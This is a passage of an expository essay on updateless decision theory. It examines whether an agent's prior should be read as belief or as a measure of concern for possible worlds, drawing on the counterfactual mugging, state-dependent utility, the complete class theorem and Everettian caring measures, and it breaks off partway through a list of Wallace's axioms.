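# The prior of an updateless agent read as a measure of concern for possible worlds

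## An updateless agent's prior and four ways of reading it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The textbook agent begins with a prior, a set of weights over the ways the world might be. As evidence comes in, it drops the possibilities that its observations rule out and scales up the rest so that the weights again add up to one. This is Bayesian updating. The agent then takes the act with the best expected result on the new weights. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does not update. It uses its prior to choose a plan covering every observation it might make, and keeps to that plan whatever it goes on to see. Wei Dai (2009) first stated the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the older idea of choosing whole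 plans to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994.

An updateless agent still gives weight to possible worlds that its observations have ruled out, and it is unclear what that weight measures. A few months after the first post, Dai suggested that the weight on a world measures how much the agent cares about what happens there. If so, an agent might have reason to bargain with someone who does not exist.

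### Worlds, policies and the updateless rule

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. If exactly one possible world really obtains, that one is the actual world. The prior gives each world w a number P(w) before the agent has observed anything, and these numbers add up to one. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each observation it might make. Utility is a number for how good a history is by the agent's own standards. Part of a world's history depends on what the agent in it does, so the utility of a world depends on the policy as well. U(w, π) stands for the utility of the history that w has when the agent follows π. (Strictly, w then covers everything about the world that the policy does not settle.)

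UDT is the theory that the agent should follow the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. A LessWrong contributor writing as AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, boiled the theory down to the same instruction: choose the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. "Unconditional" means that the agent does not first narrow the sum to the worlds that fit what it has seen.

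Dai's own formulation treats a world as a computer program and the agent as a subroutine that such programs call. The subroutine receives an input, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output, which is its decision. The agent has preferences about how a whole list of programs should run. If what it wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, then a probability distribution over the programs, together with a utility function on the run of each, can represent those preferences. So in UDT's first publication, Dai introduced the weights on worlds as part of a description of what the agent wants. A second set of probabilities is needed because the agent may have a program's full text and still be unable to work out what the program will do. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the possible runs.

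McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalized two versions of the theory. In the original version, the agent looks for the best output to the input it has received. In Dai's revision, UDT1.1, the agent evaluates every complete mapping f from inputs to outputs before considering any input, then applies the best one to whatever input it receives. The value of a mapping is Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where E is a list of histories, one for each program, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the agent implemented f. If the agent is certain how each program would run under f, M assigns probability 1 to a single list, and the sum over E reduces to that list's utility, U(E). If U(E) is also a weighted sum of the utilities of the separate histories, the result is V(π), with f as the policy.

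### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case in which UDT and updating lead to different choices comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in this literature, reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

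Before the toss, an agent that will pay on tails can expect

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and an agent that will refuse can expect nothing. After tails, an updating agent gives the heads world a weight of zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. An updateless agent still gives each world a half, finds the policy of paying better by $4,950, and hands over the money.

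Nesov designed the problem to rule out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears of the arrangement only after the toss, so it had no chance to bind itself in advance. Omega will never come back, so paying does nothing for the agent's reputation. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so an agent who accepts it might hope that the coin landed heads in another branch and that its counterpart there collects the prize. Nesov therefore stipulates a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in nearly all branches, so the $10,000 is paid in almost none of them.

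Readers of the post immediately disagreed. One argued that anyone should want to be the sort of person who pays, because such a person has an even chance of getting $10,000, and that being such a person means paying when the time comes. Another replied that the coin had already landed, so paying now could not raise the chance of a prize. Both readers' arithmetic is correct, but they use different weights and disagree about which weights should govern the choice.

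Another exchange under Nesov's post shows how much the decision to pay depends on the prior. A commenter invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives No-mega's arrival a weight of p and Omega's arrival 1 − p. With Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another participant objected that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has arrived, but this assumes that the agent updates on Omega's arrival. If one or the other visits, an updateless agent that meets Omega knows that No-mega did not come, but still needs p to decide whether to pay.

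### How fixed weights reproduce updating

UDT usually recommends what an updating agent would do anyway, and it would be hard to take seriously if its advice were strange everywhere. This agreement follows from simple algebra.

Take any policy and alter it at a single observation o, so that on seeing o the agent does b where it would have done a. In ordinary cases this changes the history only of worlds in which the agent does observe o. In all other worlds the altered instruction never comes into play, their terms in the sum are the same for both policies, and they cancel in the comparison. The agent is left to compare

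Σ P(w) × U(w, a) with Σ P(w) × U(w, b),

where both sums run only over worlds in which it observes o, and the rest of the policy stays as it was. An updating agent compares the same two sums after dividing every weight in them by P(o), the total weight of the worlds where o occurs. Dividing both by one positive number cannot change which is larger. The two agents act alike, although one has revised its weights and the other has left them alone. Dai made the point in terms of programs: the agent can ignore those that its choice does not affect, and need not set their probabilities to zero and rescale the others.

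One example is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, which *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) treats as weighing how bad it would be to get soaked against the burden of carrying the umbrella. Suppose carrying it lowers utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers utility by 5. The agent looks at the sky in the morning, and its prior covers four worlds.

| World | Prior weight | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
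|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning, rain later | 0.30 | −1 | −5 |
| Cloudy morning, dry later | 0.20 | −1 | 0 |
| Clear morning, rain later | 0.05 | −1 | −5 |
| Clear morning, dry later | 0.45 | −1 | 0 |

On a cloudy morning, taking the umbrella contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 to the value of the policy, and leaving it contributes 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5. On a clear morning, taking it contributes −0.5 and leaving it contributes −0.25. The best policy is therefore to take the umbrella when the sky is cloudy and leave it when the sky is clear. An agent that sees clouds and updates raises its probability of rain to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and gets an expected value of −1 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it. These values are twice the updateless ones, so their order is the same. The clear-sky worlds make up half the prior but don't affect which choice is best under clouds.

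An updateless agent can also act as if it learns from a run of evidence. In an example of Dai's, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent announces a probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that then appears. Every order of drawing gets the same weight, and the weights never change. The best policy is still to announce the share of red among the balls that remain. After a first red ball this is 4/9, because four ninths of the orders that begin with red continue with red. To announce it, the agent only has to look up the entry for "one red so far" in a policy that it could have written out beforehand. The orders that begin with white keep their full weight, but they don't affect that entry.

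The derivation needs to assume that utilities add up world by world, and that what the agent would do on making the observation has no effect in worlds without it. The counterfactual mugging violates the second assumption. Changing the instruction for tails from "refuse" to "pay" lowers the tails term by ½ × $100. Omega's behaviour in the heads world depends on the same instruction, so the change also raises the heads term by ½ × $10,000, and the heads term no longer cancels.

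Soares and Fallenstein conclude that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy, and that where it is not, agents who choose by policy do better than agents who condition. An agent that selects policies can always choose to act like an updater, but an updater cannot always follow the best policy. This is correct if policies are evaluated using the prior. But to someone who has just seen the coin land tails, the policy-chooser is $100 worse off, so the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that the prior should still be used after the observation.

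### The weight on a world that is not actual

Most people read a prior as a set of beliefs, so that P(w) is how likely the agent thinks w is to be the actual world. Before the toss, the agent believed heads had probability one half. Now that it has seen tails and trusts Omega completely, it believes heads has probability zero, yet it still multiplies $10,000 by one half.

A defender of the belief reading can answer that the half records an earlier belief, and that a sensible agent carries out the plan it would have made while it held that belief. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), which sorts the reasons for acting updatelessly, argues that an agent that foresees such problems has good reason to commit itself to policies beforehand, but that this gives no reason to pay if the agent was "born into" the mugging and met Omega before it had made any commitment.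 The defender must also say which earlier belief should count, since an agent has had many states of opinion and had none before the first. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, is sympathetic to this family of theories but finds it extremely unclear from what state of knowledge an agent should evaluate its policies.

Another way to keep the belief reading is to deny that the agent knows the coin fell tails. Perhaps Omega predicts by simulating people and the agent is the simulation, in which case its payment may earn money in the real world, where the coin fell heads. As noted in the 2023 post, this drops the assumption that Omega is honest. It also depends on how Omega predicts, since a coarse simulation of a complicated agent might behave differently from the original.

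According to the same post, the agent may also be motivated by preferences about what happens in the counterfactual world itself. This motive requires neither an earlier commitment nor doubt about the coin, and it can apply to an agent that has faced the problem since it came into existence. But if Omega had bet on the trillionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin, the alternative would be mathematically impossible, and the author finds preferences about impossible worlds nonsensical.

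Whether anyone can care about a world without thinking it real is disputed. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* grants in a footnote that such concern would justify updateless behaviour without any claim about what exists. It then dismisses the idea as a formal trick, arguing briefly from psychology that people do not care about things they do not at some level believe in. Dai, replying under the post, was less restrictive about UDT's background and held that updatelessness about matters of fact fits well with modal realism, the doctrine that all possible worlds exist. Updating gives unobserved worlds a weight of zero, and it is hard to see why one should do that if those worlds exist anyway.

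### Dai's four readings

Dai's second post of 2009, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, asks what probabilities mean if they are weights on possible worlds. Dai had held, or at least considered, four answers at one time or another, and found problems with each.

On the belief reading, which is the mainstream one, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds contain no life, so on this view we have been extraordinarily lucky. We also have no information about what process, if any, selected the real world, so we have no basis for choosing one set of weights over another.

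Suppose instead that all possible worlds are real, and that the weights are beliefs about which of them I am in. Then nothing has to select a single real world, and we don't need luck to be alive, because all the worlds with life in them are real. But before I have observed anything, I seem to have no reason to think I am in one world rather than another, and yet Dai says the weights cannot all be equal. The post doesn't explain why they can't be. One reason is that if there are infinitely many worlds, equal positive weights cannot add up to one.

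A third possibility is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Writers on the subject call this supposed quantity "reality fluid" or "measure". For example, if infinitely many computers each ran a program made of random digits, worlds that a short program can generate would appear on more of the machines, and in that sense there would be more of them. This reading faces new versions of the objections to the belief reading. It seems arbitrary that some worlds should get more of the fluid, and before observing anything the agent knows nothing about how the fluid was distributed.

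On the last reading, the caring reading, all possible worlds are real, and the weight on a world is how much the agent cares about it. Dai explains that standard theories use the weights only to multiply utilities, so a weight can serve as a degree of concern as well as a degree of belief. Under this reading, a world's weight is called its caring weight, and all the caring weights together make up the caring measure. These weights look arbitrary too. Dai replies that this may be less of a problem, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, but also worries that this reply adds another hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved.

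All four readings face the problem of arbitrariness, which Dai considers the main difficulty. The prior is meant to express total ignorance, yet any definite set of numbers contains some information. The best-known candidate for a neutral prior is the simplicity prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program can describe. In its usual form, each extra binary digit in the program halves the weight. One attraction is that this prior favours the ordinary expectation that the sun will keep rising. Matolcsi points out that a program in which the sun stops rising after 1 June 2026 is longer than one without that exception.

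But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The definition has to specify a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Matolcsi imagines a contorted one whose language has "Bigfoot is standing next door" built in, so that a world with Bigfoot next door gets a very short description. Defenders of the simplicity prior answer that switching machines changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. Matolcsi replies that nobody has unlimited evidence, and one has to decide now whether to open the door. Dai had raised the same problem in 2009, asking where the information comes from if the prior incorporates a choice of machine.

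Evolution may have given us useful information about the world through our genes, so that we don't start from ignorance. Dai argues that we can trust this information only to the extent that evolution works like a long process of Bayesian updating. That process would have needed its own prior, so the puzzle remains.

These considerations led Dai to lean towards the caring reading, as "the most tolerant of arbitrariness". This is a limited recommendation, because the caring reading derives the weights no better than its rivals do. It only removes the need to derive them, since nobody has to derive their values from a state of ignorance. Commenters on the post immediately asked whether an agent could then pick any weights it found pleasant.

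Dai's other reason is more persuasive for anyone already drawn to UDT. Dai wrote that the caring reading fits the idea that maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating is only an approximation to UDT that works in most situations. In the mugging, seeing tails changes the agent's beliefs about which world is actual and about which world it is in, so on either of those readings the old weight of one half is out of date. Seeing tails does not change how much the agent cares about the person in the heads world. If the weights measure concern, they can therefore stay fixed when evidence comes in, as UDT requires. Reality fluid shares this advantage, since looking at a coin does not make the world where it fell the other way exist any less, but that reading also requires a physical or metaphysical quantity that nobody has measured or explained.

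The caring reading has since found a following. *What does "probability" really mean?* (2022), which returned to Dai's question on LessWrong, records its author's impression, not based on a survey, that many people there preferred a "measure of caring" to an "objective reality-fluid". The author had reservations about that view.

Dai's wording of this reading combines two claims, that all possible worlds are real and that the weights express concern, but an agent can accept the second without the first. *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already allowed for this. It takes as its default setting the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that we cannot rule the hypothesis out. The second is that we may have preferences directly about mathematical structures, in which case they need not exist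 "physically" for us to care how they turn out. An agent with such preferences could think that only one world is actual and still give weight to the others. The question of dealing with someone who does not exist arises for this agent.

### Trade without contact

Such dealing would be an extreme form of acausal trade, an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot interact, each acting on what it infers about the other. The idea builds on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein discuss. Two identical deterministic agents must each cooperate or defect, with no communication. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Neither agent's choice affects the other's, so an agent that considers only the effects of its choice will defect, because defecting gives it 1 more whatever the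 other does. But the two run the same procedure and will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. An agent that takes this into account cooperates purely out of self-interest. Soares and Fallenstein hold that it would also be prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is not an exact copy but is 90% certain to make the same choice.

Acausal trade extends this to agents who differ and may want different things. Each agent concludes, by inference alone, that the other will help it if it helps the other, and so it does. A commenter on the 2023 post about motives for UDT describes updateless choice in the same way, as an agent in one situation coordinating with its counterparts in other situations by adopting a policy they all share. On this description, the agent that pays Omega after tails gives up $100 so that its counterpart after heads can have $10,000.

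That counterpart is a merely possible agent, one that exists in some possible world but not in the actual one. If the prior consists of beliefs, knowing that a partner does not exist looks like a sufficient reason to do nothing for it. But an agent whose prior consists of concern may still have reason to help, because learning that a world is not actual need not make the agent care less about what happens in it.

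## Two agents with different probabilities who always choose alike

We cannot tell from an agent's choices whether its prior consists of beliefs or of concern, because choices depend only on the product of a world's weight and the utility of what happens there. For example, two agents, Ada and Ben, might each receive a good in either of two possible worlds, in both, or in neither.

| Agent | World | Probability | Value of the good there | Product |
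|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Ada | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

An option that delivers the good with chance x in world 1 and chance y in world 2 is worth 8x + 2y to both Ada and Ben. If they can have either the good for certain in world 2 or a 30% chance of it in world 1, both compare 2 with 2.4 and choose the 30% chance. They will agree about every other offer too, although Ada thinks world 1 is four times as likely as world 2 and Ben thinks the two are equally likely.

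### The rescaling identity

Let p be any set of weights on worlds, and let q be any other set that is positive wherever p is. Then for every world w and every policy π,

p(w) × U(w, π) = q(w) × [U(w, π) × p(w)/q(w)].

Summing over worlds gives the value of the policy, so an agent with weights q and the utilities in square brackets rates every policy as the original agent does. Ben's utilities come from Ada's in this way: 10 × 0.8/0.5 = 16 and 10 × 0.2/0.5 = 4. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, give an equivalent recipe that multiplies each state's probability by a positive number, divides the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescales the new probabilities to add up to one. Any positive numbers will do, so one pattern of choice fits infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities.

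The identity also applies to the counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.01 and tails 0.99, but multiplies utilities in the heads world by 50 and in the tails world by 0.5/0.99. Paying Omega is then worth 0.01 × 500,000 − 0.99 × 50.5, which is again about 4,950.

The condition on q matters because once the agent has seen tails, its probability that the heads world is actual is zero, and no finite utility there can add to the expected value of paying if the agent uses that probability as its weight. An agent that pays because of the $10,000 in the heads world therefore cannot be weighting worlds by its present beliefs about which one is actual. Its behaviour doesn't show whether the weights represent an earlier belief, a continuing concern, or a mixture of the two.

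### How Savage obtained a unique probability

The best-known theory of rational choice seems to contradict this. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain postulates acts as if it maximised expected utility with one particular probability function. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) examines how Savage derives that function. He starts with a set of states, of which exactly one obtains, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent ranks all the acts. Savage infers the agent's beliefs from its bets. If it would rather win a prize in the event E than win the same prize in the event F, he concludes that it thinks E more likely.

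The inference requires the prize to be worth as much in E as in F. Two of Savage's postulates seem to secure this. One requires an agent that prefers one consequence to another to keep that preference given any event that makes a difference to its choices. The other requires its ranking of bets on different events to stay the same whatever the prize. But Ben can satisfy both. If he values everything four times as much in world 1 as in world 2, he never reverses a preference between two goods, and he bets on world 1 whatever the stakes. Savage's method would credit him with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which are Ada's. (Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states, but in 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a version that works with finitely many.)

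The probability is unique only if the utility of a consequence must be the same in every state. As Karni and colleagues point out, the postulates do not imply this. Theorists add it when they choose how to represent the preferences. Without it, Baccelli concludes, all we can firmly infer about an agent's beliefs from its preferences over acts is that it gives positive probability to any event that makes a difference to its choices. We cannot even tell which of two such events it thinks more likely.

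An agent's probabilities can be inferred from its bets by assuming that some good has the same value in every state, but the result depends on which good is chosen. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this with currencies in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utility. In a simple version, a dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 150 yen in state B, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in A and winning a dollar in B. If dollars are worth the same to the agent in both states, it thinks the states equally likely. But the same agent would rather win 100 yen in A, where they are worth a dollar, than in B, where they are worth 67 cents. If yen are worth the same to it in both states, its probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its bets fit this assumption just as well as the first.

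### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, describes a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. Someone offers him a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads. He may think her chances are exactly even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her.

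Baccelli considers four ways in which the husband, here called Mr. Smith, might react to his wife's death. If he would become more cautious about money, or would prefer having less of it, his bets violate one of the two postulates, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. An observer can't detect the other two reactions from his bets. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, but would enjoy every dollar half as much if she died. His bets satisfy all the postulates, and Savage's method gives success a probability of two thirds. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the method gives failure a probability of zero, although he thinks it as likely as success.

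A weight of zero can therefore mean either that the agent is sure an event will not happen or that it does not care about anything that would follow. Baccelli calls the first kind of event "cognitively null" and the second "conatively null". Similarly, when an agent ignores a world, the belief reading is that it is sure the world is not actual, and the caring reading is that it does not care what happens there.

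Savage answered Aumann by describing the consequences more fully. Mr. Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just $50, and each of these can have a fixed value. Baccelli objects that the theory requires the agent to rank every assignment of consequences to states, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. Aumann had noticed the same problem. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes an example from Aumann's letter, an act that gives "sunshine if it rains".

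The difficulty is worse for possible worlds, since each world includes its whole history. Schipper considers states so detailed that each specifies the result of every available action. For example, owning a firm might yield $100 or nothing, and not owning it might also yield $100 or nothing. In one of the four resulting states, both actions yield nothing. An act that pays $100 in every state would have to pay $100 in that one, which contradicts the state's definition. Schipper shows that on such a set of states, every constant act, meaning one with the same consequence in every state, leads to this kind of contradiction. Yet Savage's method relies on constant acts to compare values between states. Someone who wants to show that Ada's utilities are the natural ones and Ben's are distorted needs an outcome that is clearly the same in both worlds, and fully described worlds may not share one.

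### Questions that no choice can answer

Economists have tried to separate belief from value without assuming that value is constant. In Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, which Baccelli favours, the agent also ranks imaginary lotteries that specify the probabilities of the states. If asked to suppose that each world has a chance of one half, Ada would not mind which world the good turned up in, while Ben would rate it four times as high in world 1. Dividing the products by the utilities inferred from these answers gives the probabilities, 8/10 = 0.8 for Ada and 8/16 = 0.5 for Ben.

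However, nobody can offer Ada these lotteries as real options, so she has to say what she would prefer if she held different beliefs. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choice in some such way. Dreze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, also find that choices do not identify probabilities when the agent faces nature alone, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences.

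The approach also assumes that how much an agent cares about an outcome depends on how likely the outcome is. An agent that fits the caring reading might reject this assumption. If it cares about what happens in world 2 whether or not world 2 is actual, then supposing that world 2 has an even chance of being actual gives it no reason to care more or less. Ben and such an agent would answer the hypothetical questions differently even if they made all the same choices. An agent's answers might therefore show which reading it accepts, but only through its reports about itself.

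Jacques Drèze proposed another method, which uses bets on events that the agent can influence. It does not apply here, because the agent cannot influence which world w in the UDT formula obtains.

### Total chocolate and multiplied chocolate

All of this assumes that the agent's preferences can be written as a sum with one term for each world. Dai's original formulation doesn't require this, because it assigns utility to a whole list of histories. A participant in a forum discussion of UDT illustrated the difference with an example about chocolate.

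Suppose an agent wants to maximise the total chocolate it gets in two world-programs, c₁ + c₂. This is the same as maximising ½c₁ + ½c₂, so it makes the same choices as an agent that is unsure which program it is in and gives each a probability of one half. But the first agent may be certain that both programs run, or regard the question of which one is real as meaningless, and want chocolate in both.

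Now suppose the agent cares about the product, c₁ × c₂. A bar in one program is worth nothing to it if there is none in the other, but a bar in each is worth 1. If its utility were a sum of separate terms, one for each program, the value of a bar in one wouldn't depend on the other, and a bar in each would also be worth nothing. So no prior over the two programs reproduces these preferences, even if the value of chocolate can differ between them.

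The zeros matter in this argument. If the agent always gets some chocolate in both programs, ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, which fits an equal prior. But the two rankings can still differ over gambles. If a coin decides whether both programs get one bar or both get three, the expected product is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If the coin instead decides which program gets one bar and which gets three, the product is always 3. Each program has the same chances in both gambles, so an agent that adds up separate values would be indifferent between them.

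The product agent cares about how the worlds compare with each other, which is hard to understand if only one of them is real and the prior gives each world's probability of being that one. The caring reading can allow such preferences, but the agent then no longer has a separate caring weight for each world. A utility function over combined histories also doesn't remove all probability from UDT, since the agent still needs Dai's "mathematical intuition" about how the programs will run.

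### Weights from the complete class theorem

One might still hope to derive the weights, and their meaning, from the requirement that an agent not waste opportunities. *Complete Class*, a LessWrong post by abramdemski (2018), recommends a family of results from statistics as a foundation of this kind. In the basic version, there are finitely many worlds and actions, and each way of deciding has one result in each world. A way of deciding is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The complete class theorem states that every admissible way of deciding is best for some set of weights on the worlds.

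*Complete Class* gives an example with three actions, which yield (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two worlds. Neither of the other actions beats (2, 2) in both worlds. But tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected 5.5 in each, so (2, 2) is not admissible once the agent may randomise. No weights favour it either, since at least one of the other actions scores 5.5 or more whatever the weights are. The geometric proof uses the fact that the agent's achievable results form a convex region. For any admissible point on the region's edge, a straight line separates the region from everything better, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Some weights may be zero, as the commenter jessicata showed with a counterexample to the post's first statement of the theorem.

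The theorem allows an agent choosing between whole policies either to pay Omega or to refuse. Both policies are admissible because paying does better in the heads world and refusing does better in the tails world. An agent that refuses acts as if the heads world had a weight below 1/101, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a weight of 1/2 to one this low.

The theorem also does not determine what the weights measure. The post next replaces the worlds with people and the actions with collective decisions. The same proof then shows that if no alternative to a decision would be better for everyone, the decision maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities, a result close to one by the economist John Harsanyi. Here a weight measures how much a person counts, not the probability that this person is the real one. The post cautions that sharing a derivation does not make expected utility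 and social utility the same, and this caution also applies to using the theorem to support the caring reading.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that the theorem assumes a utility function. *Complete Class* sketches a way to assume less, by building a separate utility scale within each world from the agent's preferences there. But each scale has an arbitrary unit, and by the rescaling identity, halving the unit in one world halves the weight that world needs to produce the same choices.

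jessicata also commented, and abramdemski basically agreed, that the theorem shows only that some weights can rationalise a decision. People may have reached the decision by bargaining, without using any weights. An agent that follows UDT does calculate with its prior, so its weights are more than an observer's summary, but they could still be either probabilities or degrees of concern.

### Preferences that reach into other worlds

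In the comments, abramdemski raised a related puzzle about an agent that is unsure which values are right. Suppose vegetarian values are right in one world and meat-eating values in another, and the agent uses a prior over both to choose a single policy. Each set of values might apply only to its own world, or it might be "nosy" and also apply to how much meat people eat in the other world.

The commenter cousin_it considered nosy preferences irrational and not worth modelling. Another commenter, Diffractor, disagreed, arguing that someone who saw a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided torture was good could reasonably hope that a cosmic ray would change their minds. Diffractor's worry was the practical one that a policy giving every set of values some influence would let nosy values partly determine what happens in worlds where they are wrong.

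abramdemski thought it plausible that the problem has a limit, because an agent that puts some of its caring measure on other worlds has less left for its own. Suppose each set of values has a prior weight of one half and one unit of concern to distribute. If the vegetarian values move 0.3 of theirs to the meat-eating world, they have a weight of 0.15 there against 0.5 for the local values, and their weight at home falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Concern with a fixed total behaves much as probability does.

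But concern does not have to add up to a fixed total, as probability does. If the vegetarian values could add three units of concern for the other world without giving up any for their own, they would outweigh that world's local values by 1.5 to 0.5. For an agent with one set of values, the total makes no difference, because doubling every caring weight does not change its choices. When several sets of values share a policy, someone has to decide how much concern each may have, and the analogy with probability does not justify any particular answer.

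### Belief without bets

The rescaling identity answers one objection to the caring reading, that an agent's behaviour would show its weights to be beliefs, but it is not evidence that the caring reading is true. By the same identity, an agent whose weights really are concern can behave exactly like one with ordinary beliefs, or like one whose weights are any mixture of the two. Anyone who concluded that there is no fact about belief beyond these products would have to say the same of Mr. Smith. In Baccelli's version, he is a surgeon who knows the procedure his wife is considering. Before she agrees to it, she wants his opinion on how likely she is to survive, and learning the product of that probability and his enjoyment of money would not help her.

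So a defender of the belief reading can reject the assumption that beliefs are whatever explains choices. *Complete Class* itself says that "belief is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet". Beliefs also guide what an agent expects to experience, change in response to evidence, and can be more or less accurate.

We cannot reliably measure the accuracy of people's beliefs by paying them according to how close their stated probabilities come to the truth. Such payments are also bets, and Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility distorts them. Suppose Ben announces a probability r for world 1 and loses an amount of money equal to (1 − r)² if world 1 obtains and r² if world 2 does. If money, like the good, is worth four times as much to him in world 1, he does best by announcing 0.8, although he believes 0.5. The defender therefore has to treat accuracy as a standard that beliefs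 should meet for its own sake.

That view of belief is reasonable, but it does not help to explain UDT. An appeal to accuracy can show that the agent has beliefs as well as concerns, but not that the probability of one half it still assigns to heads after seeing tails is one of its current beliefs.

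## Quantum branches weighted by concern

Ada's and Ben's choices could not show whether their weights were beliefs or concern. Philosophers of physics have studied a clearer case, an agent who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. She is therefore certain that every possible outcome of a measurement will happen in some branch of the universe. If she still weights the outcomes when she chooses a bet, the weights cannot be her probabilities for which one will be actual.

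Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the outcome's weight, and the weights add up to one. According to the Born rule, an outcome's weight is its probability, and experiments agree with the rule extremely well. In the textbook account, a measurement selects one outcome at random. Everett's followers drop that step and keep only the deterministic equations. The branches then arise through decoherence, a process that stops the large-scale parts of the quantum state from interfering with one another. The mathematics still includes the weights, but their connection to probability is no longer obvious.

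### Caring about several successors

Simon Saunders responded that a person about to branch should still feel uncertain about which of her successors she will become. Greaves (2003) rejected this in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin. Afterwards one successor sees "up" and another sees "down", and each is related to Alice by memory and causation as a later self normally is. Greaves assumes that there is no further fact about which of them is really Alice. Alice therefore already knows every relevant fact before the measurement and has nothing to be uncertain about.

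Greaves replaced uncertainty with concern. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in survival is having future selves who are suitably connected to one's present self. Alice will have two such selves, so she has reason to care about both, but their interests can conflict and she needs some way to weigh them. Greaves's caring measure is a set of numbers, adding up to one, that represent how much Alice cares about each branch. Greaves proposed that a rational person's numbers equal the quantum weights.

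Greaves illustrates this with a form that Alice may sign before the measurement. If she signs, her "down" successor gets chocolate and her "up" successor has to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and let "down" have a weight of 2/3 and "up" 1/3. Signing is then worth

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3,

so Alice should sign. With the weights reversed, signing would be worth −1/3. If she cared equally about both successors, she would be indifferent.

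The calculation is the same as for a gamble with a two-thirds chance of chocolate, but Alice is certain that one successor will eat olives, and she accepts this for the sake of another whom she cares about twice as much. Greaves denies that the low-weight successor is less real, since being real is all or nothing, but is willing to say that there is "less of" her. This is close to the idea of reality fluid.

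### Deriving the weights from rational choice

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person who believes in many worlds has to use the Born weights. Wallace (2009) turned the argument into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The first step compares two bets on a measurement whose outcomes, "up" and "down", have equal weight. Bet A pays a prize on "up", and bet B pays the same prize on "down". After the payment, each successor erases every trace of the measurement except the prize. Both bets then leave the universe in the same quantum state, in which branches with a prize have half the weight and branches without one have the other half.

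Three of Wallace's axioms turn this into a conclusion about preferences:

- State supervenience: the agent's preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't mind extra branching that leaves all the rewards as they were.
- Diachronic consistency: if her successors in every branch prefer one continuation to another, so does she.

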